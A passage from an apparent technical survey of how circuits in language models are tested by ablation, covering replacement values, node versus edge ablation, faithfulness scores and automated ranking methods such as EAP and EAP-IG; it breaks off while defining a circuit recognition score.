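Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, reversed the usual design by leaving every attention head running and testing whether a small set of MLP neurons could support arithmetic in three Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. Earlier work had found neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as a sum falling within a certain range. Naganna and colleagues asked whether a model uses the same neurons when a problem is written as a formula, Python code or a word problem.

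For each format, they replaced each neuron's activation with its activation from another prompt and ranked the neurons by how much this changed the probability of the right answer. They selected the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. In the largest model, they kept these neurons from layer 16 onward and replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons in those layers with their averages. The heads and the earlier MLPs ran normally.

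The score is 1 for the intact model and 0 for the model with every head and MLP neuron replaced by its average activation. For addition and subtraction, the score approached 1 when the circuits had roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division improved more gradually as the circuits grew. Random sets of the same size scored lower. In the reverse test, ablating only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

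Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. The selected neurons evidently carry information that determines the answer.

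These neurons still need attention heads to bring the numbers in the problem to the final token. Naganna and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the late MLPs, with attention and earlier layers intact. Wang and colleagues did the reverse, isolating a few heads while leaving the MLPs intact. A researcher who tests only one kind of component might therefore locate a behaviour in a few heads or a few neurons even if the model needs both.

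### Models trained without MLPs

If a model has no MLPs, a successful keep test can't depend on them. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained very small transformers on a symbolic version of the task of naming the recipient. A one-layer model with two heads, no MLPs and no rescaling of the residual stream reached perfect accuracy. A two-layer model with one head per layer performed about as well as one with several heads.

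Two heads are therefore enough to solve the task when a model learns nothing else. GPT-2 small, however, learned to predict ordinary text, and its heads rely on the MLPs they were trained with. Adhikari's result concerns what heads can learn to do, so it is compatible with the −1.1, which describes what the heads in a particular model do.

An earlier study, *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023), tested a circuit in a small language model trained without MLPs on English text and Python code. (One later account says the model has two layers, but it has heads in four.) A docstring is a description that programmers write inside a function, often with one line for each argument. If a function has the arguments "load, size, files, last" and the docstring has already described "load" and "size", the next line should start with "files".

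The model could get this right in several ways, such as counting lines or excluding names that the docstring has already used. Heimersheim and Janiak wanted to isolate another method, which is to find the most recently described argument in the function's definition and output the one after it. They added extra arguments to the definition so that the other methods would give wrong answers. This lowered the full model's accuracy from about 75% to 56%, compared with 17% for guessing.

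They traced the method to a few heads. In the example, some heads record at the position of "files" that the argument before it was "size". Others move information to the end of the prompt, showing that "size" was the last argument described. Two heads in the last layer match these two references to "size", attend to "files" and copy it. Head 1.4 takes part in two of these steps and behaves differently depending on the token at the position it is processing.

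Heimersheim and Janiak then replaced the outputs of all other heads with outputs from prompts that had different argument names. With eight heads, accuracy was 42%. Adding a ninth raised it to 48%, and adding two more raised it to 58%, slightly above the full model's 56%. They used batches of 50 prompts, so the difference between 56% and 58% may be a single prompt. They added the last three heads because doing so improved the score, which makes the match less impressive than if they had fixed the set beforehand. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy to 72%, so 56% is not the most that the model's heads can achieve.

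Head 0.5 in this circuit mostly transforms the vector of the token at its own position, which resembles the proposed role of the first MLP in GPT-2 small. Overwriting the head could change the logit difference by up to 1.1, but forcing it to attend only to its own position lowered the difference by less than 0.1. Without an MLP in the first layer, the model seems to use a head to prepare token vectors for later layers. Heimersheim and Janiak also found that a three-layer model with MLPs could do the docstring task, while the three-layer model without MLPs could not. MLPs and an extra layer of heads therefore appear partly interchangeable in this family of models.

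Miller and colleagues later rescored the docstring circuit. The original test ablated nodes, so a head outside the circuit sent its replacement output to every later component, and the heads inside the circuit could all influence one another. But Heimersheim and Janiak's explanation also specifies which heads pass information to which others. Miller and colleagues tested this by ablating edges, overwriting what one component passes to another wherever the circuit has no connection between them. This gave a very different score from the original 58%. Restricting each connection to the token positions named in the explanation made the score drop sharply. Overwriting with averages instead of values from other prompts raised the edge-ablation scores considerably. Because the model has no MLPs, these differences must come from which connections the experimenters cut and what they substituted for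 the missing information, rather than from MLPs left running.

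## What replaces the removed components

When researchers remove an attention head's output, they must replace it with something. Michel and colleagues used zeros, Wang and colleagues used averages over prompts with three names, and Heimersheim and Janiak used outputs from prompts with different argument names. These replacements leave different amounts of information in the model, and some disturb the remaining components more than others. The same set of heads can therefore recover very different shares of the model's performance depending on the replacement.

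### Zeros, noise, averages and values from other prompts

Suppose a head writes only two numbers at the end of the prompt about Mary and John. The first is 5 whenever a name should come next. The second is 2 if that name is Mary and −2 if it is John, so the head writes (5, 2) on this prompt. The table shows what each of the four common methods would substitute for (5, 2).

| Method | Replacement for (5, 2) | Information lost | Information left |
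|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | Everything | Nothing |
| Noise | (5, 2) plus random numbers, such as (6.1, 0.7) | Part of both signals | A blurred version of both |
| Mean ablation | (5, 0), averaged over prompts about Mary and prompts about John | Which name is right | A name comes next |
| Resample ablation | (5, −2), copied from a prompt about John | Mary is the right name | A name comes next, plus a false signal for John |

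Because the residual stream is a sum, setting a head's output to zero has the same effect as deleting the head. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) explains that mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the head with a fixed vector.

Deleting a head sets its output to zero, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. In the example, later layers have always received a 5 from this head when a name should come next. If they receive a 0 instead, they may stop working properly, even if the model never needed this head to distinguish Mary from John.

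García-Carrasco and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters when GPT-2 small predicts the last letter of an acronym, such as the O in CEO after "The Chief Executive Officer". They worked backward from the last layer, ablating one component at a time and deleting it permanently if the model's predictions barely changed. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

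With zero ablation, pruning could remove only about 20% of the non-embedding parameters before accuracy collapsed, and repeated runs gave inconsistent results. With mean ablation, it could remove all but two of the 144 heads and the model still got every acronym in the validation set right, with all twelve MLPs running. When MLPs were also pruned, a model with three heads and six MLPs scored 83.6%.

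A high score under zero ablation can also mislead. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a comparison set of heads in Llama-3B that kept much of the model's accuracy when all other heads output zeros. Zeroing the comparison set did far less damage than zeroing the proposed circuit. The heads outside the comparison set may have been redundant, or some may have interfered with the task, so zeroing them helped.

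Noise usually removes less information than the other methods because it is added to the original value rather than replacing it. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), call this a partial ablation. They tested GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the vectors for the subject ("Eiffel Tower" in this example) lowered this to 12.3%, while replacing those vectors with constants lowered it to 8.7%. The gap suggests that the noisy vectors still carried some information about the subject.

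### The choice of reference prompts

Mean and resample ablation both need a reference distribution, the set of prompts that supplies the replacement values. Two experiments that use mean ablation can remove different information, depending on how they average. Wang and colleagues averaged separately for each position in each template. For the same task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses an average over every position in 96 prompts, which also removes the information that distinguishes the final "to" from the second "John".

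Miller and colleagues found that the score of the 26-head circuit rose steadily as they averaged the replacement values over more three-name prompts. One likely reason is that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of their names, which fade as more names enter the average.

Resampling inserts information from another prompt, which can steer the model toward a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues showed this in a circuit that Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced every component's output with its average, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they instead used the outputs from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%.

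The circuit also scored 0% with resampling, because the replacement values carried a signal for the wrong sport. The original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so the score does not refute its claim.

How much resampling removes depends on how closely the two prompts match. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the target word next.

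The replacement values came from a prompt in which only the last five words were different. Heads cannot attend to later positions, so every activation at the first 16 positions was the same in both prompts. Resampling therefore changed nothing at those positions, and the information at the target word's own position stayed intact.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used resampling to find circuits, whose average accuracy ranged from 42% in the smallest model to 96% in the best one. When they instead used averages over altered prompts, which also removes information from the first 16 positions, circuits scored between 14% and 68%. When they used zeros, circuits in the larger models fell to near chance. The comparison also favored resampling because the search had used it to select the circuits.

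*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, in early experiments, circuits reached good scores much more easily with values patched in from another prompt than with averages, but the circuits found with patched values were less complete. Inserting arbitrary values from the range seen in pretraining was a harder test than inserting averages. Resampling can thus be more lenient or stricter than mean ablation, depending on where the values come from.

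### Combinations that no prompt produces

Resampling gives each component only values it would produce on some prompt. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) cite this as a reason to prefer resampling to noise or constants. However, values that are each realistic may never occur together.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a circle to illustrate how combining parts of two possible vectors can produce an impossible one. Suppose that a model's internal vectors have two numbers and always lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both possible vectors, gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the circle. They prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce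 such vectors unless the possible values fill a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three widely used interventions on real models all shifted the internal vectors away from their usual distribution.

Such a shift is harmless if it does not affect what later layers compute, but it is a problem if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues show that such a pathway can produce the answer the experimenter expects, so a high score in a keep test could come partly from a pathway that plays no role in the intact model. A low score could come from conflicting information, as when some heads respond to Mary and John while the values from other heads describe Alice, Paul and Kate.

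### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm performance. In deletion, the model loses information that the component supplied. In spoofing, the replacement adds false or contradictory information, as (5, −2) does by pointing to John. They wanted to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, so they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

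a* = argmin_a E_{X∼D} [ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here X is a prompt from the task's distribution D, and M(X) is the intact model's prediction. M_A(X, a) is the prediction when component A outputs the constant a on every prompt. L measures how far apart the two predictions are, for example by KL divergence. E averages this distance over prompts, and argmin_a selects the constant a* with the smallest average. In the two-number example, a* might be close to (5, 0), which still indicates that a name comes next but does not favor Mary or John.

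There is no formula for calculating a* directly, so Li and Janson generally start from the component's mean output and adjust it by gradient descent, repeatedly taking small steps that reduce the average difference.

The best constant does no more harm on average, as measured by L, than any other replacement that is independent of the prompt. Zeros and means are constants, so the search for the best constant already includes them. Resampling from random prompts inserts a different constant each time, and the average harm of many constants cannot be lower than the harm of the best one. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing causes any additional harm from these methods.

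They tested this by ablating each head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the recipient. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. The last figure was 32% when the mean was taken over three-name prompts instead. By this measure, about two thirds of a typical component's apparent importance under mean ablation comes from the replacement value, not from the missing information.

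Small circuits also matched the full model more closely under optimal ablation. The best 1,000-connection circuit that Li and Janson found with this method differed from the full model 62% less than the best they found with mean ablation, and 88% less than the best with resampling.

Circuits that researchers had found by hand also compared better with alternatives under optimal ablation than under the other methods. Under optimal ablation, the manual circuit for naming the recipient was fairly close to the best circuit of the same size, which had a 29% lower loss. For the greater-than task, the best circuit of the same size had a 42% lower loss than the manual one. Under the other methods, an automated search found circuits that were smaller than the manual ones and had 84–85% lower loss on the first task and 70–84% lower loss on the second.

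Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, because the manual circuits came from detailed study of the model. But this assumes that the manual circuits contain the right components, which is part of what a keep test should establish.

Optimal ablation measures how well the remaining components can do when the removed ones are replaced with constants fitted to help them, which is different from showing how the model normally works. Zhang and colleagues scored the 26-head circuit with three kinds of replacement, on a scale where 1 matches the full model's average logit difference and 0 matches that of a model with all the candidate components ablated.

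| Replacement | Score | Same choice as the model when it is right | Same choice as the model when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over three-name prompts | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resampled from three-name prompts | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal constants | 0.906 | about 100% | 10.0% |

Optimal constants scored lower than means because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the model's whole output distribution, while the score compares only two names. The constants also did not help the circuit reproduce the model's errors, although they were fitted to match its wrong predictions as well as its right ones. The model erred on only 135 of the 13,000 fitting prompts, so those prompts had little influence. Resampling reproduced more errors, but it also made the circuit disagree with about 9% of the model's correct choices. Some of the matching errors may therefore occur simply because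 the circuit gets more names wrong.

### Six choices in an ablation experiment

Miller and colleagues identify six choices involved in testing a circuit, one of which is the replacement value. The last column gives the settings for Wang and colleagues' keep test.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, or learned features | Heads |
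| Component type | Nodes, edges or branches | Nodes |
| Value | Zero, noise, mean or resample | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those outside the circuit's specified positions | Specific positions |
| Direction | Destroy information on an ordinary prompt, or restore it on an altered prompt | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | Complement |

A node is a component's whole output, an edge is what one component passes to another, and a branch is a complete path from the input to the output. Branches allow the most precise tests, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

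### Nodes and edges

A node ablation can leave connections intact that the proposed circuit does not contain. In Wang and colleagues' explanation, duplicate token head 3.0 informs S-inhibition head 8.6, which steers name mover 9.9:

- **In the circuit:** head 3.0 → head 8.6 → head 9.9 → answer
- **Not in the circuit:** head 3.0 → head 9.9

Head 3.0 writes its output into the residual stream at the second "John". Head 9.9 can read that position too, so it can receive the output directly rather than through head 8.6. In a node ablation, the experimenter keeps all three heads and overwrites the rest, which leaves this direct path intact. In an edge ablation, the experimenter gives head 8.6 the real output of head 3.0 but gives head 9.9 a replacement, so only the edge ablation tests whether the proposed connections are enough.

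The restoring direction has a similar gap, because everything that reads from the restored heads receives their information, including components outside the circuit.

### Rescoring the 26-head circuit

Miller and colleagues repeated the keep test on Wang and colleagues' circuit with different settings, using averages over 100 three-name prompts where the test called for means. Three changes affected the score:

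- Edge ablation gave substantially higher scores than node ablation.
- Resampling gave lower scores than means. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Treating all token positions alike gave lower scores than restricting the circuit to the positions in the original explanation.

The version that uses edges and specific positions is closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which includes both. Its median score was well over 100%, so on a typical prompt the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. This median over prompts is not directly comparable with the original 87%, which is a ratio of two averages. Miller and colleagues find the result concerning and argue that if Wang and colleagues had seen scores like this, they would have been much less confident in their circuit and might have included different connections.

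Edge ablation cuts connections that node ablation leaves intact, and a position-specific test keeps each head at fewer positions. These stricter tests gave higher scores, probably because the additional connections and positions they remove work against the right answer on balance, much as the negative name movers do. If so, the high scores show that the circuit carries enough information to choose the right name but omits influences that lower the full model's performance.

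For other circuits, the choice of replacement value can change the result substantially. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits for the same task from Edge Pruning, a method that learns which connections to keep. These circuits scored 1.00 with resampling, an almost perfect match to the full model, but 1.49 with means, overshooting it by about half.

Resampling can also raise the score. For the Python docstring task, Zhang and colleagues tested three circuits that automated methods had found. Switching from means to resampling raised one circuit's score from 0.73 to 0.92 and another's from 0.65 to 0.84, but lowered the third's.

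### When extra connections add 85 percentage points

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways of testing the circuits in their copying experiment. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the connections that the search selected. Source-level evaluation keeps all outgoing connections from any component that has at least one selected connection, so it works much like a node ablation. Source-level evaluation raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

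That figure comes from a reduced circuit in Pythia-1.4b, the largest of the five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits under five conditions, four with words from different frequency ranges in the training text and a control that mixed them. They then kept only the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4b, this reduced circuit had an accuracy of about 12% with only the selected connections, and about 97% with all outgoing connections from the same components. The gain was smallest in Pythia-70m, at 22 percentage points.

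The complete circuits in Pythia-1.4b already averaged 88% with only their selected connections, so source-level evaluation could have raised that average by at most 12 points. The core's 85-point gain therefore shows how well source-level evaluation can hide missing connections, not how much it typically inflates a complete circuit's score. A researcher who saw only the core's 97% score would conclude that the core was nearly sufficient, although its own connections usually failed to copy the word.

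Extra connections helped the core but seem to have hurt the 26-head circuit when it was rescored. The core lacked connections that copying needs, and source-level evaluation restored many of them. The 26-head circuit already had enough connections to choose the right name, so adding others could bring in opposing signals. Node-level scores are therefore not a reliable upper bound on edge-level scores.

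### A model with a known circuit

Nobody knows the correct circuit in an ordinary language model in advance, so Miller and colleagues also used tiny transformers that were compiled from code with a program called Tracr rather than trained. One of these calculates, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

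The model has two layers with one head each, but it uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's head. The MLP marks which letters are "x", and the head averages these marks over the positions so far. To compute this average, the head also needs the position of each letter, which it gets through a direct connection from the input.

Whether this connection belongs to the correct circuit depends on the ablation:

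1. With zero ablation, the head loses the position information and can no longer select the right letters, so the circuit has to include the connection.
2. With resampling, the replacement comes from another sequence. The third position has the same position code in every sequence, so the head still receives what it needs and the circuit can leave the connection out.

This difference affected an earlier comparison of circuit-finding methods. Conmy and colleagues (2023) tested three automated methods on this model and another compiled model. They judged the results against the circuits that zero ablation requires, although the methods used or approximated resampling, and none of the methods fully recovered those circuits. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work with edges and judged all three against the circuits that resampling requires. All three recovered these circuits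 perfectly.

### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly determines which task a circuit has to perform. For the sentences about Mary and John, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next, and mean ablation if it only has to select the right name. Mueller and colleagues similarly argue that the prompt supplying the replacement values largely defines the task. For example, if that prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to favor the right name over a random name rather than simply produce the right name.

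The compiled model strongly supports this conclusion because the same connection is necessary or unnecessary depending on whether the replacement preserves positions, and the program's code shows exactly why. In trained models, however, this explains only some of the differences between ablation methods.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, the 26-head circuit scored much lower when removed components were replaced with values resampled from individual prompts than when they were replaced with means. Both kinds of value came from three-name prompts based on the same templates, so the circuit had the same task in each case. The lower score more likely comes from false or conflicting signals that individual prompts introduce. Choosing between nodes and edges also leaves the task unchanged, but it affects how much of the proposed explanation the test covers.

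The recommendation to use zero ablation has a related weakness, because zeros can disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to the signal that a name should come next. Replacing a component's output with its average over varied text, not just over sentences from one template, would also remove most of that signal and would probably disrupt the model less.

Some findings hold under every replacement that researchers have tried. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a language model sees addition examples in which every answer is one too high, and it continues the pattern. Ablating a chosen set of heads made it return to ordinary addition on 100% of test problems, whether the replacements were zeros, means or values specific to each problem. Because the results were identical, accuracy could not show smaller differences between the methods.

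*Conditional Co-Ablation* compares how well two methods identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small, using a measure that is 0.5 for random rankings and 1 for perfect ones. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.60 when zeros replaced the original values, 0.69 with resampled values and 0.75 with means. The paper's proposed method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with every replacement, including random noise. The replacement value can therefore affect which heads seem important even when an experimenter removes only one at a time, but some ways of measuring importance are much less sensitive to it.

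## How the recovery score is computed

The recovery score depends on what researchers measure in the model's output, what level of performance they count as zero recovery, and how they average over prompts. If they test circuits of several sizes, it also depends on how they summarize the results. Two researchers can therefore keep the same heads, overwrite the rest with the same values, and still report different percentages.

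### What to measure in the output

Most of the experiments described so far used the logit difference. It changes gradually, so it can show that a head strengthens the model's preference for "Mary" even if the head doesn't change which name has the higher logit. But it doesn't account for any tokens other than the two names.

The probability of the right answer does depend on the other tokens. It would fall if a circuit made "the" more likely, even if the relative probabilities of the two names stayed the same. When a task has several right answers, researchers can add up their probabilities. For example, any plural verb is correct after "The keys on the cabinet". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) scores this task as the total probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus that of verbs that do not.

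Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first, and it depends on which answers are compared. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B ranked the recipient's name first on 71% of prompts when all tokens were compared, and on 100% when only the two names were. Accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers an answer, and it is poor at distinguishing circuits whose scores are close to chance or to 100%.

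KL divergence compares the model's whole prediction with the circuit's:

KL = Σ_t p_M(t) · log( p_M(t) / p_C(t) )

Here p_M(t) and p_C(t) are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to token t. KL divergence can be computed without specifying a wrong answer, so it works for any task. However, it rises even when a circuit changes something irrelevant to the task, such as how probability is split between "the" and "a". It also doesn't show whether the circuit does the task better or worse than the model.

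Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference in their benchmark, MIB. They add that no measure is perfect, and that the measure helps define the task, as the replacement prompts do.

### What counts as zero

The simplest recovery score divides the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's, F(C) ÷ F(M). This gave 87% for the 26-head circuit. The score is zero when the circuit favors neither answer on average.

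Many later papers use a normalised score instead:

faithfulness = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) ÷ ( m(M) − m(∅) )

m is the measure the researchers chose, and ∅ is the empty circuit, which is the model with every candidate component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does only as well as the empty circuit and 1 (or 100%) if it matches the full model.

The two scores are equal if the empty circuit gives both answers the same probability, but they can differ widely if the replacement values come from a prompt with the opposite answer. Hanna and colleagues illustrate their test with a model continuing "The keys on the cabinet". The model gives "are" a probability 0.25 higher than "is". When every connection carries values from "The key on the cabinet", it gives "is" a probability 0.30 higher than "are", so the empty circuit scores −0.30. Their example circuit scores 0.23, which is 92% by the plain ratio and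 96% after normalisation. The gap is wider for weaker circuits. A circuit that gave both words the same probability would score 0% by the plain ratio but 0.30 ÷ 0.55, or 55%, after normalisation.

Conversely, when the empty circuit already favours the right answer, the plain ratio overstates the circuit's contribution because it includes performance that would remain without the circuit. The normalised score subtracts that performance. But if the empty circuit does almost as well as the full model, the score's denominator is close to zero, and small differences in performance produce very large percentages.

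If only heads are candidates for the circuit, the MLPs still run in the empty circuit, so normalisation subtracts the performance they achieve without information from the heads. It does not subtract what the MLPs contribute when the kept heads supply them with information, so a normalised score cannot replace ablating the MLPs.

### An invented example

Suppose that researchers test a circuit on four prompts and get these logit differences. The numbers are invented.

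| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 125% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | −50% |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 56% |

Suppose also that the empty circuit averages 1. The researchers could report any of four results:

| Score | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means, 2.5 ÷ 3.5 | 71% | The circuit gets prompt 4 wrong, and its excess on prompt 1 offsets part of its shortfall elsewhere |
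| Mean of the four ratios | 56% | The same offsetting, and the extra weight on prompt 4, where the full model's preference is weakest |
| Accuracy | 75%, against 100% for the full model | The circuit's preference is only half as strong as the model's on prompt 3, and stronger on prompt 1 |
| Normalised score, (2.5 − 1) ÷ (3.5 − 1) | 60% | The differences between prompts, and how well the empty circuit does |

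These results are all correct, but averaging the absolute gap across prompts is a more direct check. The gaps are 1, 0, 2 and 3, so the circuit differs from the full model by 1.5 per prompt on average, even though their average scores differ by only 1.

### The order of averaging and the spread across prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, the 26-head circuit scored substantially higher. The same change lowers the score in the invented example, so neither order always gives a higher score.

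Averaging percentages gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the full model has almost no preference. For example, the model's average logit difference was only about 0.02 when Lisa was the giver and Katie the recipient. A circuit with a logit difference of 3 on such a prompt would recover 15,000% of the model's preference. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent.

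Papers from 2026 still define the score differently. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as an average of ratios, one for each prompt. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) averages the logit differences before dividing.

Division by small numbers explains the extreme values but probably not all of the variation. Miller and colleagues also report the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the prompts' scores, which a few outliers barely affect. This range was as large as 50 percentage points.

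Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have similar scores across prompts. Otherwise, recoveries far above 100% on some prompts may offset recoveries below zero on others when the scores are averaged. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

### Overshoot

A circuit can score above 100% if it leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely. Without the two negative name movers, for example, the 26-head circuit had a logit difference of 4.07, which is 114% of the full model's.

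A score of 114% is worse than 100%, because the circuit's preference is stronger than that of the full model it is supposed to explain. Something in the full model makes its preference weaker. A circuit that scores 130% misstates the size of the model's preference by as much as one that scores 70%.

Overshoot is a warning sign only if researchers want to find every component with a strong effect, including those that make the answer worse. They need to do this to claim that they have explained the model's behaviour. If they only want to find the components that help the model do the task, they can reasonably leave out a negative head. Mueller and colleagues distinguish these two aims, which previous work had often mixed.

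### Ranking the components

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Automated methods usually score each component, or each connection between components, by importance, and researchers keep the ones with the highest scores.

Exact patching gives the most direct score. It replaces one component's output at a time and measures the effect. Each component needs its own run, so the computation required grows quickly. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, but Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections among its heads, MLPs, input and output. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, Vaidyanathan and colleagues needed 97 minutes to score each head this way on their slowest task.

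Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all these effects at once. It needs the model's activations on an ordinary prompt and an altered one, plus one backward pass to calculate gradients. The score for the connection from component u to component v is:

EAP score = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the ordinary and altered prompts. L is a loss, such as the negative logit difference, and ∇_v L is the rate at which the loss changes with the input to v. The product estimates how much the loss would rise if the connection from u to v carried u's output on the altered prompt.

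This estimate fails when the loss is flat around the ordinary value but changes further away. Suppose the loss is 0 whenever an activation is above 1, and rises steadily to 2 as the activation falls from 1 to −1. If the activation is 3 on the ordinary prompt and −1 on the altered one, patching in the altered value raises the loss by 2. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero.

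Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG to deal with this (IG stands for integrated gradients). It averages the slope at several points between the two prompts:

EAP-IG score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/n) Σ_{k=1..n} ∇_v L( z′ + (k/n)(z − z′) )

In this formula, z and z′ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, so each step runs the model on a blend of them. Hanna and colleagues use five steps. If we treat the single activation in the example as the blended input, the slopes at those steps would be −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.4, and multiplying it by the change of −4 gives 1.6, much closer to the true effect of 2.

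Blending also lets researchers rank components by KL divergence. EAP cannot do this because it takes its gradient from the unaltered model, whose divergence from itself is zero, as is the gradient of that divergence.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered nothing until they had about 1,000 connections, partly because EAP missed the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP. EAP-IG gave that connection a high score and found much better circuits. But for naming the recipient, circuits from exact patching quickly passed 80%, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% when the logit difference determined the ranking.

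They also warn against judging a method by how many components its circuits share with a known circuit. EAP's circuits share many components with ones that researchers found by hand, yet can have low faithfulness. A circuit may contain most of the right heads and still fail because it lacks one essential connection.

A third group of methods learns a mask. Each component gets a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its real output to keep, with the replacement value making up the rest. Training adjusts all the numbers at once to preserve the model's behaviour, usually with a penalty for keeping too many components. The mask therefore reflects how components work together, whereas exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG score each one separately.

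When scores can be negative, researchers must also decide how to rank components with negative scores. A head with a large negative score enters the circuit early if they rank by absolute value, but last if they keep the sign. Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute value, although they note that keeping the sign would produce circuits that perform the task better.

### From a ranking to a curve

Researchers can use a ranking of components to build a series of circuits, keeping the top 1%, then the top 2% and so on, and plot each circuit's faithfulness against its size. The curve must end at 100% faithfulness because the last circuit is the full model.

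Mueller and colleagues use ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections. They summarize the curve in two ways, where f(C_k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and the line at 100%, and zero is best. Joining the ten points with straight lines approximates both areas.

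The two scores treat overshoot in opposite ways. If A is the area by which the curve rises above 100% and B the area by which it falls short, then:

CPR = 1 + A − B

CMD = A + B

Overshoot therefore raises CPR and can cancel a shortfall at other sizes. In CMD, the two add up.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition using MIB, recommends CPR for finding circuits that perform well and CMD for explaining the model's full algorithm. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes a method for correctly identifying a negative component, because adding the component lowers the circuit's score. This objection is reasonable if negative components are added before the positive ones they oppose, but once the positive ones are in the circuit, adding the negative ones should bring it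 closer to the full model. The paper that raises the objection puts its CMD results in an appendix, whereas *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports only CMD when it tests a ranking method on Llama 3.1.

Both scores also give very little weight to small circuits. Circuits containing 20% to 100% of the model account for 80% of the area, and those containing less than 1% account for only 1%. Arora and colleagues point out that even a random ranking has a CPR of about 0.25. Its circuits recover almost nothing until they include half the model, but the area under the curve from there to the full model is about 0.25.

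### A score that favours small circuits

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed the circuit recognition score, or CRS, to give small circuits more weight:

CRS = Σ_j w_j · min(1, f(ℓ_j)) ÷ Σ_j w_j

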